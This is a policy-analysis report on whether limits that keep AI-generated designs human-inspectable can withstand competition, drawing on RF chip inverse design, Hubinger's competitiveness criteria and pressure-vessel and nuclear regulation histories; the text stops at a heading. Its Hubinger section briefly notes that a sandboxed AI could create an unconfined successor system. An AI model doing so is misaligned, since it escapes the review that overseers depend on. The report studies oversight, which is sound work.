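# Whether Limits on AI-Generated Designs Can Survive Competition Between Firms and States

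## What the restriction is and how competition could undo it

Engineers increasingly hand part of their work to design generators, AI systems that produce designs for things to be built or run, such as chips, mechanical parts, programs or organisms. A generator's design space is the set of all designs it can propose, and a design-space restriction is a rule that confines the generator to part of that space. The restriction discussed here allows only inspectable designs, which are designs that a competent human reviewer can examine in reasonable time to find out how they work and how they could fail.

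Limiting AI-generated designs to those reviewers can check lets people keep some understanding of what they build. But the best design reviewers can check may perform worse than the best design overall, in which case a firm or state that abandons the rule can outdo one that keeps it. Safety rules in shipping, aviation and nuclear power have faced similar pressure, with mixed results.

### An example from radio chips

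Radio-frequency chips send and receive the signals in phones, car radars and satellite links. Part of each chip consists of passive structures, pieces of metal whose shape determines which frequencies pass and how much power the signal loses. Zhou and Sengupta (2026), in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, contrast two ways of designing them. Traditionally, an engineer takes a template from textbook theory, such as a coil or a length of transmission line, and tunes its dimensions. Each template has one known function. In inverse design, the engineer specifies the performance and a program finds the shape. The program divides the area into a grid and fills each tile with metal or leaves it empty. A genetic algorithm, which creates new layouts from the best-scoring old ones, then changes tiles until the layout meets the specification in simulation. The result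 looks like a QR code. An 18 by 18 grid allows about 2<sup>324</sup> patterns, a number with 98 digits, and textbook shapes make up a tiny fraction of them.

AI generators with restricted design spaces already exist. *MOTIF-RF* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that uses a set of known templates to design on-chip transformers, which are paired coils that pass a signal from one circuit to the next. Sengupta's group at Princeton has built a generator with two modes. According to Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss*, one mode produces highly unconventional layouts for maximum performance, and the other produces layouts closer to traditional ones, which engineers can more easily analyse, debug and validate. The engineer chooses the mode, but a design-space restriction would make the second one compulsory.

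The restriction addresses a danger in how optimisers work. An optimiser searches for whatever scores best on the listed measurements, and unlisted properties have no effect on the search. A chip layout might meet its target at 40 GHz and also emit interference at a frequency that nobody simulated. An engineer knows where to look for that kind of trouble in a familiar coil, but Zhou and Sengupta write that there is no established method for finding out what went wrong when a pixelated layout's performance shifts after manufacture. A bad radio chip costs its maker money, but a flawed reactor component or engineered microbe could harm people who never agreed to the risk. In a thought experiment from the AI safety literature, someone asks an AI system for a cheap fusion generator to power a house. The machine works as promised and its owner publishes the plans, never having thought to ask whether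 it could also be used to make a bomb. The stronger the optimiser, the further its designs can be from those that reviewers know how to question.

Tests cover only the conditions that testers think of, and they work best when failures are frequent and small enough to learn from. This weakens the reply that testing can stand in for understanding, as it did for aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone knew its mechanism. Developers of generators seem to accept that testing has these limits. *Simulator-Refined Diffusion for Radio-Frequency Inverse Design* (2026) warns that its method is subject to simulation error and is not sufficient validation for safety-critical use, which needs expert review and physical tests.

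A design can be inspectable without being conventional, though convention is the easiest proxy for inspectability. In *Inverse Design of Integrated Photonic Components for Visible-Light Applications*, Stockinger, Šimić and colleagues (2026) used an optimiser to shape a tight bend for guiding light on a chip. On close inspection, they recognised several features, including a sideways offset where the bend meets the straight channel, which earlier work had linked to lower losses, and mirror-like structures along the outer edge that keep light from escaping.

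Better tools could also widen the range of designs that engineers can inspect. Zhou and Sengupta gave a language model text versions of 22 layouts, without a calculator or simulator. The model traced the connections correctly in all 22 and wrote out an equivalent circuit for each, a set of textbook components that should behave like the metal pattern. An engineer can then check that circuit. The model was much worse at working out what a layout was for, and named the intended frequency to within 15% for only three of eight optimiser-made designs. In a separate test, it tried to repair seven faulty layouts, with a limit of twelve changed tiles and five simulations each. All seven improved and five met their specification. This is early evidence, because each repair ran only once and the experiment didn't compare the model with a simple search using the same resources. A reviewer who relies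 on such a model may also repeat its mistakes, and a circuit that explains normal operation doesn't list the ways a part can fail.

### What the restriction costs

The performance gap is how much better the best unrestricted design performs than the best permitted one. Nobody can measure it exactly, because nobody knows the best design of either kind, but comparisons between optimiser-made and conventional parts give a rough estimate.

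Photonic chips, which carry light instead of electrical current, provide a measured example. In *Inverse-Designed Silicon Nitride Nanophotonics*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made three components shaped by an optimiser: a splitter that separates light by wavelength, a sorter that separates it by spatial pattern, and a mirror. The parts are up to 500 times smaller than their predecessors, according to Live Science's *Beyond human intuition*, and the mirrors reflect up to 98.5% of the light. But the smallest splitter leaked more light between its two channels when manufactured than in simulation. The simulated leakage was −8 dB, while the finished device leaked about −7 dB in one channel and −3 dB in the other, the latter roughly triple the simulated power. Bi and colleagues attribute the extra leakage to fabrication defects such as imperfect sidewall angles. The 500-fold figure measures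 only size, so a buyer who cares more about clean separation of signals might see a smaller advantage or none.

The claims for radio chips are similar but less precise. Electronics For You reports that the Princeton layouts matched those of experienced engineers and in some cases outperformed them. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, drawing on an essay by Sengupta, goes further and says the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* quotes Sengupta on such structures: "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." All of these claims come from the people who built the generator, and Electronics For You does not report how much performance engineers lose by switching to the conventional mode, the figure a regulator would most want.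 The cost of size is reported, however. Wireless Design Online (2026) puts chip area at between $5,000 and $200,000 per square millimetre.

The gap can also vary widely from task to task. The startup Architect Labs claims that its AI agents designed a processor, Frostbite, around an unusual model of computation. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* reports that Frostbite's performance per watt averages 4.59 times that of a conventional core across 25 workloads, ranging from 1.15 to 23 times. On the 15 workloads that the company held back from tuning, the average falls to 3.83 times. These figures come from the company's own simulations of a chip that nobody has manufactured, and the comparison core is of a simple type that the company declines to name. The relevant comparison for a restriction is with the best conventional processor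 for the job, which could be much better than that core.

Older evidence shows why restricting AI to familiar designs has a downside. In 2023, engineers at MIT trained a generator on thousands of bicycle frames, with the sole goal of producing similar ones. According to MIT News' *To excel at engineering design, generative AI must learn to innovate*, it produced hundreds of realistic frames, but none were significantly better than existing ones and some were heavier and weaker. A second generator, which also had performance as a goal, found lighter and stronger frames, along with some whose parts overlapped in physically impossible ways. A third, which had performance goals and a requirement that frames be physically possible, gave the best results. So a limit on designs can have no downside, or even help, when it excludes only designs that nobody could use. A restriction to inspectable designs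 has a greater downside because it also excludes some designs that work.

In some areas, a firm gives up almost nothing by following the restriction. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* describes ArchAgent, a system that writes the rules a processor uses to decide what to discard from its fast memory. ArchAgent took two days to beat the previous best rule by 5.3% on one set of multi-core workloads. On an older benchmark that researchers had already studied heavily, it took 18 days to gain 0.9%, so a firm that kept the older rule there would lose less than one per cent. The gap also doesn't matter when a customer needs a part to meet a specification and gains nothing if the part exceeds it.

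Much of the appeal of design generators is their speed, which a restriction need not remove. *Alpha-RF* (2026) describes a radio filter generator that cuts design time from hours to seconds, with results comparable or superior to those of experienced engineers. A generator that works from templates can also be fast, so its user gives up only the performance that templates can't achieve.

### Hubinger's test of competitiveness

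A restriction that puts those who follow it at a disadvantage lacks what AI safety researchers call competitiveness. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares the proposals on four criteria. The two alignment criteria are whether people would endorse the training objective and whether the trained system actually pursues it. The other two concern competition. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the proposed training method without losing that lead, and performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. Hubinger includes competition because doing nothing is perfectly safe but useless, since others will build the dangerous version anyway.

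A design-space restriction probably passes the training test, since a generator confined to templates has less to learn. It is vulnerable on the performance test, and the performance gap measures how vulnerable.

Of the eleven proposals, the one Hubinger calls STEM AI is closest to a design generator. It learns only from abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, while its developers use transparency tools to check that it considers nothing outside those problems. A system with no model of human beings would be much less able to deceive them. Hubinger calls performance competitiveness one of the biggest sticking points, because confinement to technical problems could greatly limit the system's uses. But he allows that technical problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology might bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, and STEM AI could be a perfectly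 acceptable substitute for a developer who wants those gains.

An inspectability rule would reduce the technical gains that lead Hubinger to think STEM AI might compete. STEM AI limits the subjects a system thinks about but lets it return any design within them, however strange, whereas an inspectability rule restricts the designs themselves. Hubinger also points out that a system confined to its sandbox could still create another system that is not. Reviewing each output is meant to catch this, so limiting subjects and reviewing designs would cover different risks.

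### Four ways of failing

Competition can undo a restriction without anyone repealing it. Work can move to a weaker jurisdiction, meaning a country, agency or legal category with looser rules, as when a shipowner registers a tanker in a state that inspects less. A regulator or legislature can grant a waiver, which lets one applicant or product depart from a rule that still binds others. Lawmakers might, for example, let one aircraft model enter service without a warning system that the law requires in other new models. Gradual relaxation loosens the rule for everyone through successive revisions, as happened when the American code for pressure vessels lowered its required margin of strength from 5 to 3.5. Under nominal compliance, firms formally meet the rule but the checking it called for no longer happens. For example, a software company may still require a person to approve every AI-written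 change while that person approves most of them unread.

Nominal compliance is the hardest of the four to detect, because a signature looks the same whether or not anyone understood the design.

Relaxing a rule is sometimes justified. Early rule-makers often set a safety margin without knowing how large it needs to be, and decades of service can show that it was larger than the hazard required. Similarly, if reviewers gained reliable tools for reading pixelated layouts, an inspectability rule could allow designs that are off limits today with no loss of safety. In practice, it is difficult to tell a justified change from one that merely gives in to competitive pressure, since the firms that want lower costs usually also supply the evidence that the margin is too large.

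None of the four requires bad faith. Suppose two chip makers both follow the restriction, and both prefer a market where everyone follows it to one where nobody does. If only one drops it, that firm can sell a smaller or faster chip and take customers from the other. Each firm therefore does better by dropping the rule, whatever its rival does. Both drop it and end up level again, but now they sell chips whose faults nobody can trace. This argument holds only if the gap between the chips is large enough to move customers, the harm arrives late or falls on outsiders, and there is no penalty for leaving. The section on enforcement puts numbers on these conditions. The pull may be stronger between states, because no authority above them can impose the penalty.

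Investors are already funding unconventional designs. Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026) reports a $4 billion valuation for Ricursive Intelligence, whose founders promise chip layouts that engineers would not have imagined. They cite a doughnut-shaped layout from AlphaChip, their earlier system at Google, which surprised engineers but proved to work better.

Nobody has yet imposed an inspectability rule on a superhuman design generator, so there is no direct evidence of how competitors would respond. *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, from Tom's Hardware, describes how human engineers still define the architecture of the chips that AI tools help to lay out. This report therefore draws on seven cases from other fields: pressure vessels, nuclear reactors, the Boeing 737 MAX, oil tankers, genetic engineering, AI-written software, and the safety rules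 of AI companies and governments. In each, a rule limited what people could build or release, or set how they had to check it, and somebody stood to gain by departing from it. The cases were chosen to include both rules that held and rules that gave way, so the share that survived is not an estimate of how often such rules survive in general.

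## Boiler and pressure vessel codes: a margin lowered from 5 to 3.5

A pressure vessel is a closed container that holds gas or liquid under pressure, such as a boiler, a propane tank or a chemical reactor. When one bursts, its contents expand violently and can destroy the building it is in. A thicker wall makes this less likely but costs more, so a manufacturer that thins the wall can undercut its rivals, and few buyers could tell the difference. American engineers responded by writing a minimum margin of strength into a code, which U.S. states then made law. The code has lasted more than a century, but its margin for ordinary vessels has shrunk by 30% since the 1940s.

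### How the code became binding

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote the code. According to ASME's own history, thousands of boilers exploded in the United States and Europe during the nineteenth century, and almost none of the accidents drew national attention. In March 1905, a boiler explosion levelled the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. ASME set up a committee in 1911 to write standard rules and published the first edition, dated 1914, in 1915. That edition had 114 small pages, and by 2001 the code had grown to more than 16,000 pages.

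ASME is a private society and can't compel anyone to follow its code. States and cities gave the code legal force by adopting it. *Rules for Construction of Unfired Pressure Vessels* (1943), Section VIII of the code, lists representatives from 24 states and 17 cities that had accepted at least some of the code. Today 49 states and every Canadian province have adopted sections of the code. Third-party inspectors enforce the rules, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Structural Design Notes* give insurance company employees as an example. An insurer that would have to pay for an explosion has a reason to inspect closely. Under the 1943 rules, the manufacturer tested the finished vessel under pressure, then stamped it in front of the inspector with the code symbol, the working pressure, the year and a serial number. A National Board of state and city chief inspectors, founded in 1919, works to keep enforcement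 uniform.

Manufacturers can't easily escape such a rule by moving to a state or country with looser ones, because a vessel must meet the law of the place where it is installed. More than a quarter of the companies that ASME has accredited to make pressure parts are outside the United States and Canada. Inspectors can also check compliance easily. They can measure the wall, look up the steel and compare the stamped pressure with the result of one formula, but they have no such measurement for whether a reviewer understands a design.

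The code restricted what kinds of vessel people could build, as well as how strong the vessels had to be. ASME withheld its symbol from any vessel whose materials or type of construction fell outside the rules. Builders could use any design method within the rules, and anyone who wanted to use a new material could submit data on it to the committee.

### The step from 5 to 4

The margin takes the form of a design factor, which is the strength of the material divided by the highest stress the code allows. Strength here means tensile strength, the stress at which a sample breaks when a machine pulls it apart. In the 1943 edition, the highest allowed stress for rolled steel was one fifth of its tensile strength, a design factor of 5. A formula then gives the minimum wall thickness of a cylindrical vessel:

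t = PR / (SE − 0.6P)

P is the pressure, R the inside radius and S the highest allowed stress. E is the joint efficiency, the strength of the vessel's seams relative to solid plate. A vessel with a radius of 36 inches, a pressure of 500 pounds per square inch (psi) and seams as strong as the plate has an E of 1. If the steel has a tensile strength of 70,000 psi, a factor of 5 allows a stress of 14,000 psi, and the wall must be 500 × 36 / (14,000 − 300) = 1.31 inches thick. The two later factors give thinner walls.

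| Design factor | When it was the general rule | Highest allowed stress | Wall thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Before 1950 | 14,000 psi | 1.31 inches |
| 4 | 1950 to 1999 | 17,500 psi | 1.05 inches |
| 3.5 | Since 1999 | 20,000 psi | 0.91 inches |

The first reduction makes the wall 20% thinner, and the second makes it another 13% thinner. On this vessel, the second reduction saves roughly 100 pounds of steel per foot of length.

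Sources disagree about when the factor fell from 5 to 4, a question that engineers who assess old vessels discuss on the Eng-Tips forum. According to one reply in jharris3's thread *1949 Code Allowables*, the factor fell to 4 during the Second World War to save steel, went back to 5 afterwards and returned to 4 in the 1950 edition. In the thread *1946 ASME Sect 8*, MIMFFS dates the wartime cut to 1944 and the permanent one to 1951. Neither thread reproduces a document that would settle the question.

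Safety regulations for tanks of liquefied petroleum gas, such as propane, provide better evidence for 1950. For the same gas, the Washington Administrative Code requires a design pressure of 200 psi for tanks that follow the 1949 or earlier editions of the welding rules and 250 psi for tanks that follow the 1950 or later editions. Federal rules from OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, make the same division. The design pressure rose in the same ratio as the margin fell, 5 to 4, so the formula gives the same wall thickness in both cases. In effect, regulators cancelled the relaxation for these tanks by raising the pressure that designers had to assume.

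The Washington table also helps explain the conflicting recollections. It groups two alternative paragraphs of the 1949 edition, U-200 and U-201, with the later rules. The 1943 edition already had paragraphs with those numbers, next to the general limit of one fifth. ASME therefore seems to have run two sets of rules at once for several years, and to have allowed the smaller factor to builders who met the conditions of the alternative paragraphs. That would explain the vessel that puzzled MIMFFS, which was built in 1947 with a wall that fits a factor of 4, although the 1946 code set the factor at 5.

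A steel shortage probably drove the wartime reduction. ASME's *Standards and Certification Chronology* records that in August 1942 the War Production Board, which controlled industrial materials, had pressure ratings for steel pipe flanges revised to conserve metal. Because this record concerns flanges, it supports the engineers' account of vessels only by analogy. The war also can't explain the permanent reduction in the factor five years after it ended.

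Part of the answer may be that by 1950 the oil industry had sixteen years of experience with the smaller margin. In another thread, *ASME VIII 1943 Sections U-68 and U-69*, begun by Rubje, an engineer points out that a separate code from ASME and the American Petroleum Institute had used a factor of 4 since 1934. The Washington table is consistent with this, since it puts every edition of that code in the same column as the later ASME rules. ASME may also have wanted to remove a disadvantage for manufacturers who worked to its stricter rules, but none of these sources gives that as a reason.

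### Thinner walls in exchange for more checking

MIT OpenCourseWare's notes point out that the ASME codes set a design factor of 5 for a heating boiler but only 3 for the parts of a nuclear reactor, although a reactor is far more dangerous. The reactor's factor can be lower because its rules require much more stress analysis, material testing, control of fabrication and inspection in service, and a large factor is there to compensate for what hasn't been checked.

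ASME applied this principle on a small scale in 1943. For vessels in very cold service, it allowed a factor of 4 if the vessel was seamless, had no welds, had only small openings in its thickened ends, and was made of steel that passed impact tests. A builder who accepted a narrower choice of designs could therefore use a thinner wall. The joint efficiency in the formula works similarly. According to a reply to Rubje, a welded seam counted as 90% as strong as the plate if it passed the full set of tests, and otherwise as 80%. In the example above, at a factor of 5, the extra testing would cut the wall from 1.65 inches to 1.46, a proportional saving nearly as large as that from the 1999 relaxation.

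The principle shaped a new division of the code in 1968. In its criteria for the new rules, ASME (1969) explains that a special committee had to find out how the code could allow higher stresses "without reduction in safety". The committee concluded that the older, larger factor "really reflected lack of knowledge". The ordinary rules, now called Division 1, set the wall thickness from the main stress around the vessel. They did not require engineers to calculate the higher local stresses at corners and openings, relying instead on the factor and some standard details, such as a minimum radius for the curve of a domed end, to keep those stresses safe.

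Division 2, the alternative, had a factor of 3 but required the designer to analyse the stresses in more detail and show that repeated loading would not crack the vessel. The rules limit each type of stress according to the harm it can do. The average stress that pressure causes through the wall can burst the vessel, so its limit is low. Stress from uneven heating can often be higher, because the metal relieves it by deforming slightly. Classifying a stress can be difficult, so the committee drew up a table covering most situations to save designers from relying on their own judgement.

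Division 2 offers a model for a design-space restriction. A regulator could let design generators propose familiar shapes under simple rules and accept unfamiliar ones only with an analysis that another engineer can follow. That would reduce the performance gap, since the restriction would not exclude a better design just for being unfamiliar. But this approach depends on knowing how a design can fail. ASME's committee was able to list eight ways, including brittle fracture, fatigue and corrosion, and say which ones the calculations covered. It handled brittle fracture through the choice of material and left corrosion to the designer. For a new kind of AI-generated design, nobody may have such a list. A regulator could then accept a thinner margin because of a detailed analysis of the known dangers, leaving less protection against an unknown one.

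### The step from 4 to 3.5

The later relaxation of Division 1 was optional at first. ASME introduced it through two Code Cases, which are rules for materials and methods that the main text doesn't cover, then added it to the main text on July 1, 1999. The Welding Research Council's *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2* (1998) gave the technical justification, based on burst tests, failure data, better materials and welding, and comparisons with other countries' codes. The Hendrix Group's *Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2000) gives similar reasons for ASME's decision, citing half a century of progress in steelmaking, welding, inspection and knowledge of how cracks spread.

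Two features of the code make that explanation more convincing. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2017), in a study for the federal pipeline regulator, notes that the allowed stress still can't exceed two thirds of the yield strength, the stress at which steel begins to deform permanently. If the steel in the example yields at 38,000 psi, the limit is about 25,300 psi, so lowering the design factor below about 2.8 would save no more steel. The code also guards against brittle fracture, in which a crack runs suddenly through the metal. For a crack of a given size, the toughness needed to stop it rises in proportion to the stress. Moving from 4 to 3.5 raises the allowed stress by 14%, so the steel has to be about 14% tougher to keep the same margin. Oak Ridge found that ASME had made its toughness rules stricter and more comprehensive between the 1992 and 2015 editions.

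Division 2's margin fell by more in 2007, from 3.0 to 2.4. The Welding Research Council's bulletin had already discussed how to lower margins further, and its findings contributed to proposals for a Division 2 with several margins, the lowest 1.8, each with its own design and construction requirements.

Manufacturers stood to gain from thinner walls, and some helped pay for the research that supported them. The Pressure Vessel Research Council sponsored publication of the 1998 bulletin. In 1969 ASME had described the council, then called a committee, as a non-profit funded by subscriptions from fabricators and users of vessels. This doesn't make the findings wrong. Both groups also had reason to want safe vessels, since users work next to them and a manufacturer whose vessel explodes can lose far more than it saved on steel.

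Foreign competition is harder to establish as a motive. European codes allowed lower margins, which could make a vessel cheaper to build, and the 1998 bulletin compared ASME's rules with them. But a committee might make that comparison to match a rival, or to learn whether thinner vessels had proved safe elsewhere. The clearest record of rivalry dates from 2004, when the European Commission published a comparison of the European code, EN 13445, with ASME's. ASME sponsored studies in response, which appear in ASME (2006) and cover costs and usage as well as engineering. The Commission's study had found ASME's fatigue rules too lenient for welded areas. ASME's reply identified errors in the Commission's calculation and concluded that the two codes allowed comparable numbers of loading cycles. By then the codes were plainly competing for users, but this was five years or more after the change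 to 3.5. No source here gives competition as the reason for that change, and cheaper vessels would have appealed to American manufacturers even without a European rival.

### Old vessels and the record of failures

The code takes effect through law, so a relaxation by ASME did not reach every vessel at once. When Oak Ridge reported in 2017, federal rules for liquefied natural gas plants still cited the 1992 edition, which used a factor of 4. To adopt a newer edition, the regulator had to go through formal rulemaking and establish that the newer edition would be at least as safe. Lower, Oland and Rose (2022) later evaluated the 2021 edition in the same way in *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition of the ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code*.

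Indiana's state board decided that owners of existing vessels could use no stress higher than the one allowed when the vessel was built, and reaffirmed this unanimously in 2007. The Indiana Boiler and Pressure Vessel Safety Section's *Permitted Stress Values for Boiler and Pressure Vessel Calculations* describes the board's worry that owners would otherwise use the new stresses to justify running old vessels at higher pressures or keeping ones whose walls had worn thin. In the example above, a vessel that began with a wall of 1.05 inches could corrode to 0.91 inches and still pass at a factor of 3.5. But the case for 3.5 rested partly on better steel and welding, which a vessel from 1960 doesn't have.

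There is little evidence on whether the smaller margins led to more failures. ASME calls the safety record of vessels built to its code outstanding, but its history gives no failure rates. *Pressure vessel safety*, an article in the Oak Ridge laboratory's review, credits codes and standards for the rarity of catastrophic failures, without separating the effect of the design factor from that of better materials and inspection. The Welding Research Council examined failure data before the change to 3.5, and Oak Ridge judged the newer editions equally safe by comparing rules rather than counting accidents. Experience with the earlier step from 5 to 4 is longer. An engineer replying to Rubje reports that many vessels built with a factor of 4 under the oil industry's code have run since that era without trouble. The oldest vessels built under the 1999 rule are only about 27 years old, so corrosion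 and fatigue have had much less time to act on their thinner walls.

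## Nuclear reactor rules: fifty years of stability and the overhaul of 2025 and 2026

A nuclear power plant splits uranium atoms to heat water, and the steam drives a turbine. The fuel still produces heat after operators stop the chain reaction, because the fragments of the split atoms keep decaying. If cooling fails, the fuel can melt and release radioactive material. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, although little radioactivity escaped.

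American regulations limit the stress on a reactor's steel and the temperature its fuel may reach in an accident. Both limits have stayed at the same values for about fifty years, while the design factor for ordinary pressure vessels fell from 4 to 3.5. But since May 2025, the federal government has been rewriting the surrounding rules so that companies can build reactors faster.

### Limits on stress and temperature

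The steel that holds a reactor's coolant under pressure must meet Section III of the ASME code, which dates from 1963. The basic stress limit is one third of the steel's tensile strength or two thirds of its yield strength, whichever is lower. The steel in the earlier example, with a tensile strength of 70,000 psi and a yield strength of 38,000 psi, has a basic limit of about 23,300 psi. Designers check different kinds of stress against different multiples of that figure.

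| Kind of stress | Limit | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average stress through the wall from pressure and weight | 1 × basic limit | 23,300 psi |
| The same, plus bending | 1.5 × basic limit | 35,000 psi |
| The same, plus stress from uneven heating and from mismatched parts | 3 × basic limit | 70,000 psi |

The limit is higher for bending because bending stretches one face of a plate and squeezes the other, which leaves the middle with strength in reserve. ASME explains that a rectangular bar collapses only at 1.5 times the bending load that first makes its surface yield.

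The limit for stress from uneven heating is three times the basic limit, and it can never exceed twice the yield strength. Within that range, the steel deforms slightly when the reactor first heats up, then flexes without deforming further. Beyond it, the metal could stretch a little with every cycle of heating and cooling. The metal wouldn't actually experience the 70,000 psi in the table, because the calculation assumes that steel never yields.

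A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.55a, makes Section III binding on reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, must approve each new edition of the code before it applies. This process is slow, and the NRC did not propose adopting the 2023 edition until February 2026 (*Approval of the 2023 Edition of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers*, 2026). A schedule from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that promotes advanced reactors, lists the final rule for January 2027.

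The temperature limit is in 10 CFR 50.46. Uranium fuel sits inside thin zirconium-alloy tubes, called cladding. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency pumps have to refill the reactor before the tubes get too hot. Hot zirconium reacts with steam, which releases heat and hydrogen and makes the metal brittle, and the reaction speeds up as the temperature rises. The NRC's predecessor therefore ruled in 1974 that the calculated cladding temperature must not exceed 2,200°F (1,204°C).

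### How the margin moved while the limit stayed

Compliance with the 2,200°F limit depends on a computer model, because measuring how hot the fuel gets would mean breaking a pipe in a working power plant. The 1974 rule required pessimistic assumptions in that model. For example, the model had to assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power when the pipe broke, and that the decaying fuel gave off 20% more heat than the standard estimate.

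In 1988, after more than a decade of experiments on emergency cooling, the NRC allowed a second method. Plant owners could use realistic assumptions, an approach known as best-estimate analysis, if they also calculated the uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying below the limit. NRC guidance treated a 95% probability as high enough.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the old method gives 2,150°F for a certain plant, and the new one gives a best estimate of 1,700°F with a 95% upper bound of 1,900°F. The plant hasn't changed, but its owner now has 300 degrees to spare instead of 50, and can use some of that margin to run the reactor harder.

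Owners have used such room for power uprates, licence changes that let a reactor produce more heat. The smallest uprates rely on better instruments. A reactor licensed at 3,000 megawatts of heat had to be analysed at 3,060, with the extra 2% covering errors in measuring its power. In 2000 the NRC let owners with more accurate meters use a smaller allowance. With an error of 0.4%, the same analysis at 3,060 megawatts supports a licence for about 3,048, a gain of 1.6%. The limit and the calculated temperature stay the same, but the reactor runs closer to the conditions in the analysis.

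Other uprates raise a reactor's power by as much as 20% and usually require new equipment. The NRC says it has approved more than 150 uprates since the 1970s, which together add roughly as much electricity as eight large reactors.

The experiments showed that the old assumptions were very cautious, and owners had to supply a better analysis in return for the smaller margin, as builders did under Division 2 of the pressure vessel code. The change therefore doesn't mean that the NRC gave in to the industry. But anyone who checked only whether the 2,200°F limit was still in force would have missed it. A rule that reviewers must be able to check every AI-generated design could loosen in the same way if regulators accepted a weaker kind of checking without changing the rule's text.

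### What kept the limits in place

An owner can't run a commercial reactor without a licence, and the NRC can withdraw a licence or order a plant to shut down. The NRC stations resident inspectors at every operating plant. People whose interests a licence could affect may request a hearing, where they can challenge the application before judges. A company can hardly sell electricity from a place with looser rules, because its plant has to be near its customers' grid.

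After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the utilities added their own enforcement by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams of engineers, many on loan from other plants, to evaluate each plant about every two years. INPO gives the results to the owners' chief executives in private, so each learns how their company compares with its peers.

INPO can be forceful. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that senior management was to blame, and the company's president and chairman both left the following year.

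Plant owners also have a financial reason to press each other to be careful. They jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charges less to plants with good INPO ratings. Federal law requires every reactor owner to help compensate the victims of a serious accident at any other plant, by more than $150 million per reactor if the damage is large enough. A manufacturer of pressure vessels has less reason to worry about its rivals' safety, because it doesn't have to pay for an explosion at a rival's customer.

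However, the limits faced little competitive pressure for much of this period. Many utilities were local monopolies, and state regulators let them recover approved costs from customers. Few companies were building reactors. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) cites a count by the American Action Forum, a policy institute, of only two nuclear plants approved under the previous framework since 1989. That count seems to leave out several plants that the NRC licensed but nobody built. Because few firms stood to gain much by breaking the limits, fifty years of stability is weaker evidence about enforcement than it appears.

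### Pressure to build quickly

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. A companion order, 14301, directed the Department of Energy to approve at least three test reactors, with the goal of all three sustaining a chain reaction by July 4, 2026. The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation*, a Reuters report, describes the larger goal as quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050 to meet demand from data centres, electric vehicles and cryptocurrencies.

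Artificial intelligence (AI) accounts for part of that demand. According to NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026), Amazon, Google and Meta back the new reactors and hope they will one day supply cheap, reliable power for AI. POWER's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026) reports that the developer Aalo Atomics designs its reactors for data centres and plans to run one beside a data centre in Idaho. These articles present the technology companies as backers and customers, and neither links them to the wording of a particular rule.

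The new developers compete on speed as well as cost. A thinner pressure vessel saves steel, but a reactor that opens two years late may lose its customer to another source of power. The rules that delay projects are therefore under the most pressure.

### The Department of Energy's rewritten orders

The Department of Energy has always regulated its own reactors, which it used mainly for research and weapons work on government land. It does so partly through internal directives called orders, which it can change without asking for public comment. In the autumn and winter of 2025, the department rewrote more than a dozen of these orders for the new reactors and shared the new versions with the companies but not the public.

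NPR obtained copies and found that the department had cut over 750 pages, leaving about a third of the original length. Some of the cuts changed the substance of the rules. The new orders loosen protection for groundwater, reduce security requirements and record-keeping, and no longer require an engineer responsible for each critical safety system. They also raise the radiation dose a worker can receive before the department must open an accident investigation.

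The orders also drop a principle called "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA, which requires operators to keep radiation doses as far below the limit as they reasonably can. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, told NPR that without ALARA companies could use less concrete shielding and give workers longer shifts, which would lower costs and might raise doses.

The department says that cutting unnecessary regulation will increase innovation "without jeopardizing safety". It described the copies it had shared as part of an iterative effort and expected to publish the orders later in 2026. However, the copies NPR saw were marked "Approved".

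Christopher Hanson, who chaired the NRC from 2021 until Trump fired him in 2025, objected mainly to the secrecy, which he thinks will erode the public trust the industry needs. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected to the content, saying the administration was "taking a wrecking ball" to the oversight that had prevented another Three Mile Island. Kathryn Huff, who led the department's nuclear energy office from 2022 to 2024, called the July 2026 deadline extremely aggressive, since research reactors usually take at least two years to build. But she agrees that ALARA deserves another look, because people have often applied it more strictly than "reasonable" implies.

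The evidence for the relaxation came from an interested party, as it did for pressure vessels. In July 2025 the department's Idaho National Laboratory published a report in favour of ending ALARA and raising dose limits, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). Safety staff based mainly there were to rewrite the orders, and the laboratory also hosts most of the new test reactors. The rewritten orders had no public comment period in which other specialists could test the report's reasoning.

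### The NRC's own overhaul

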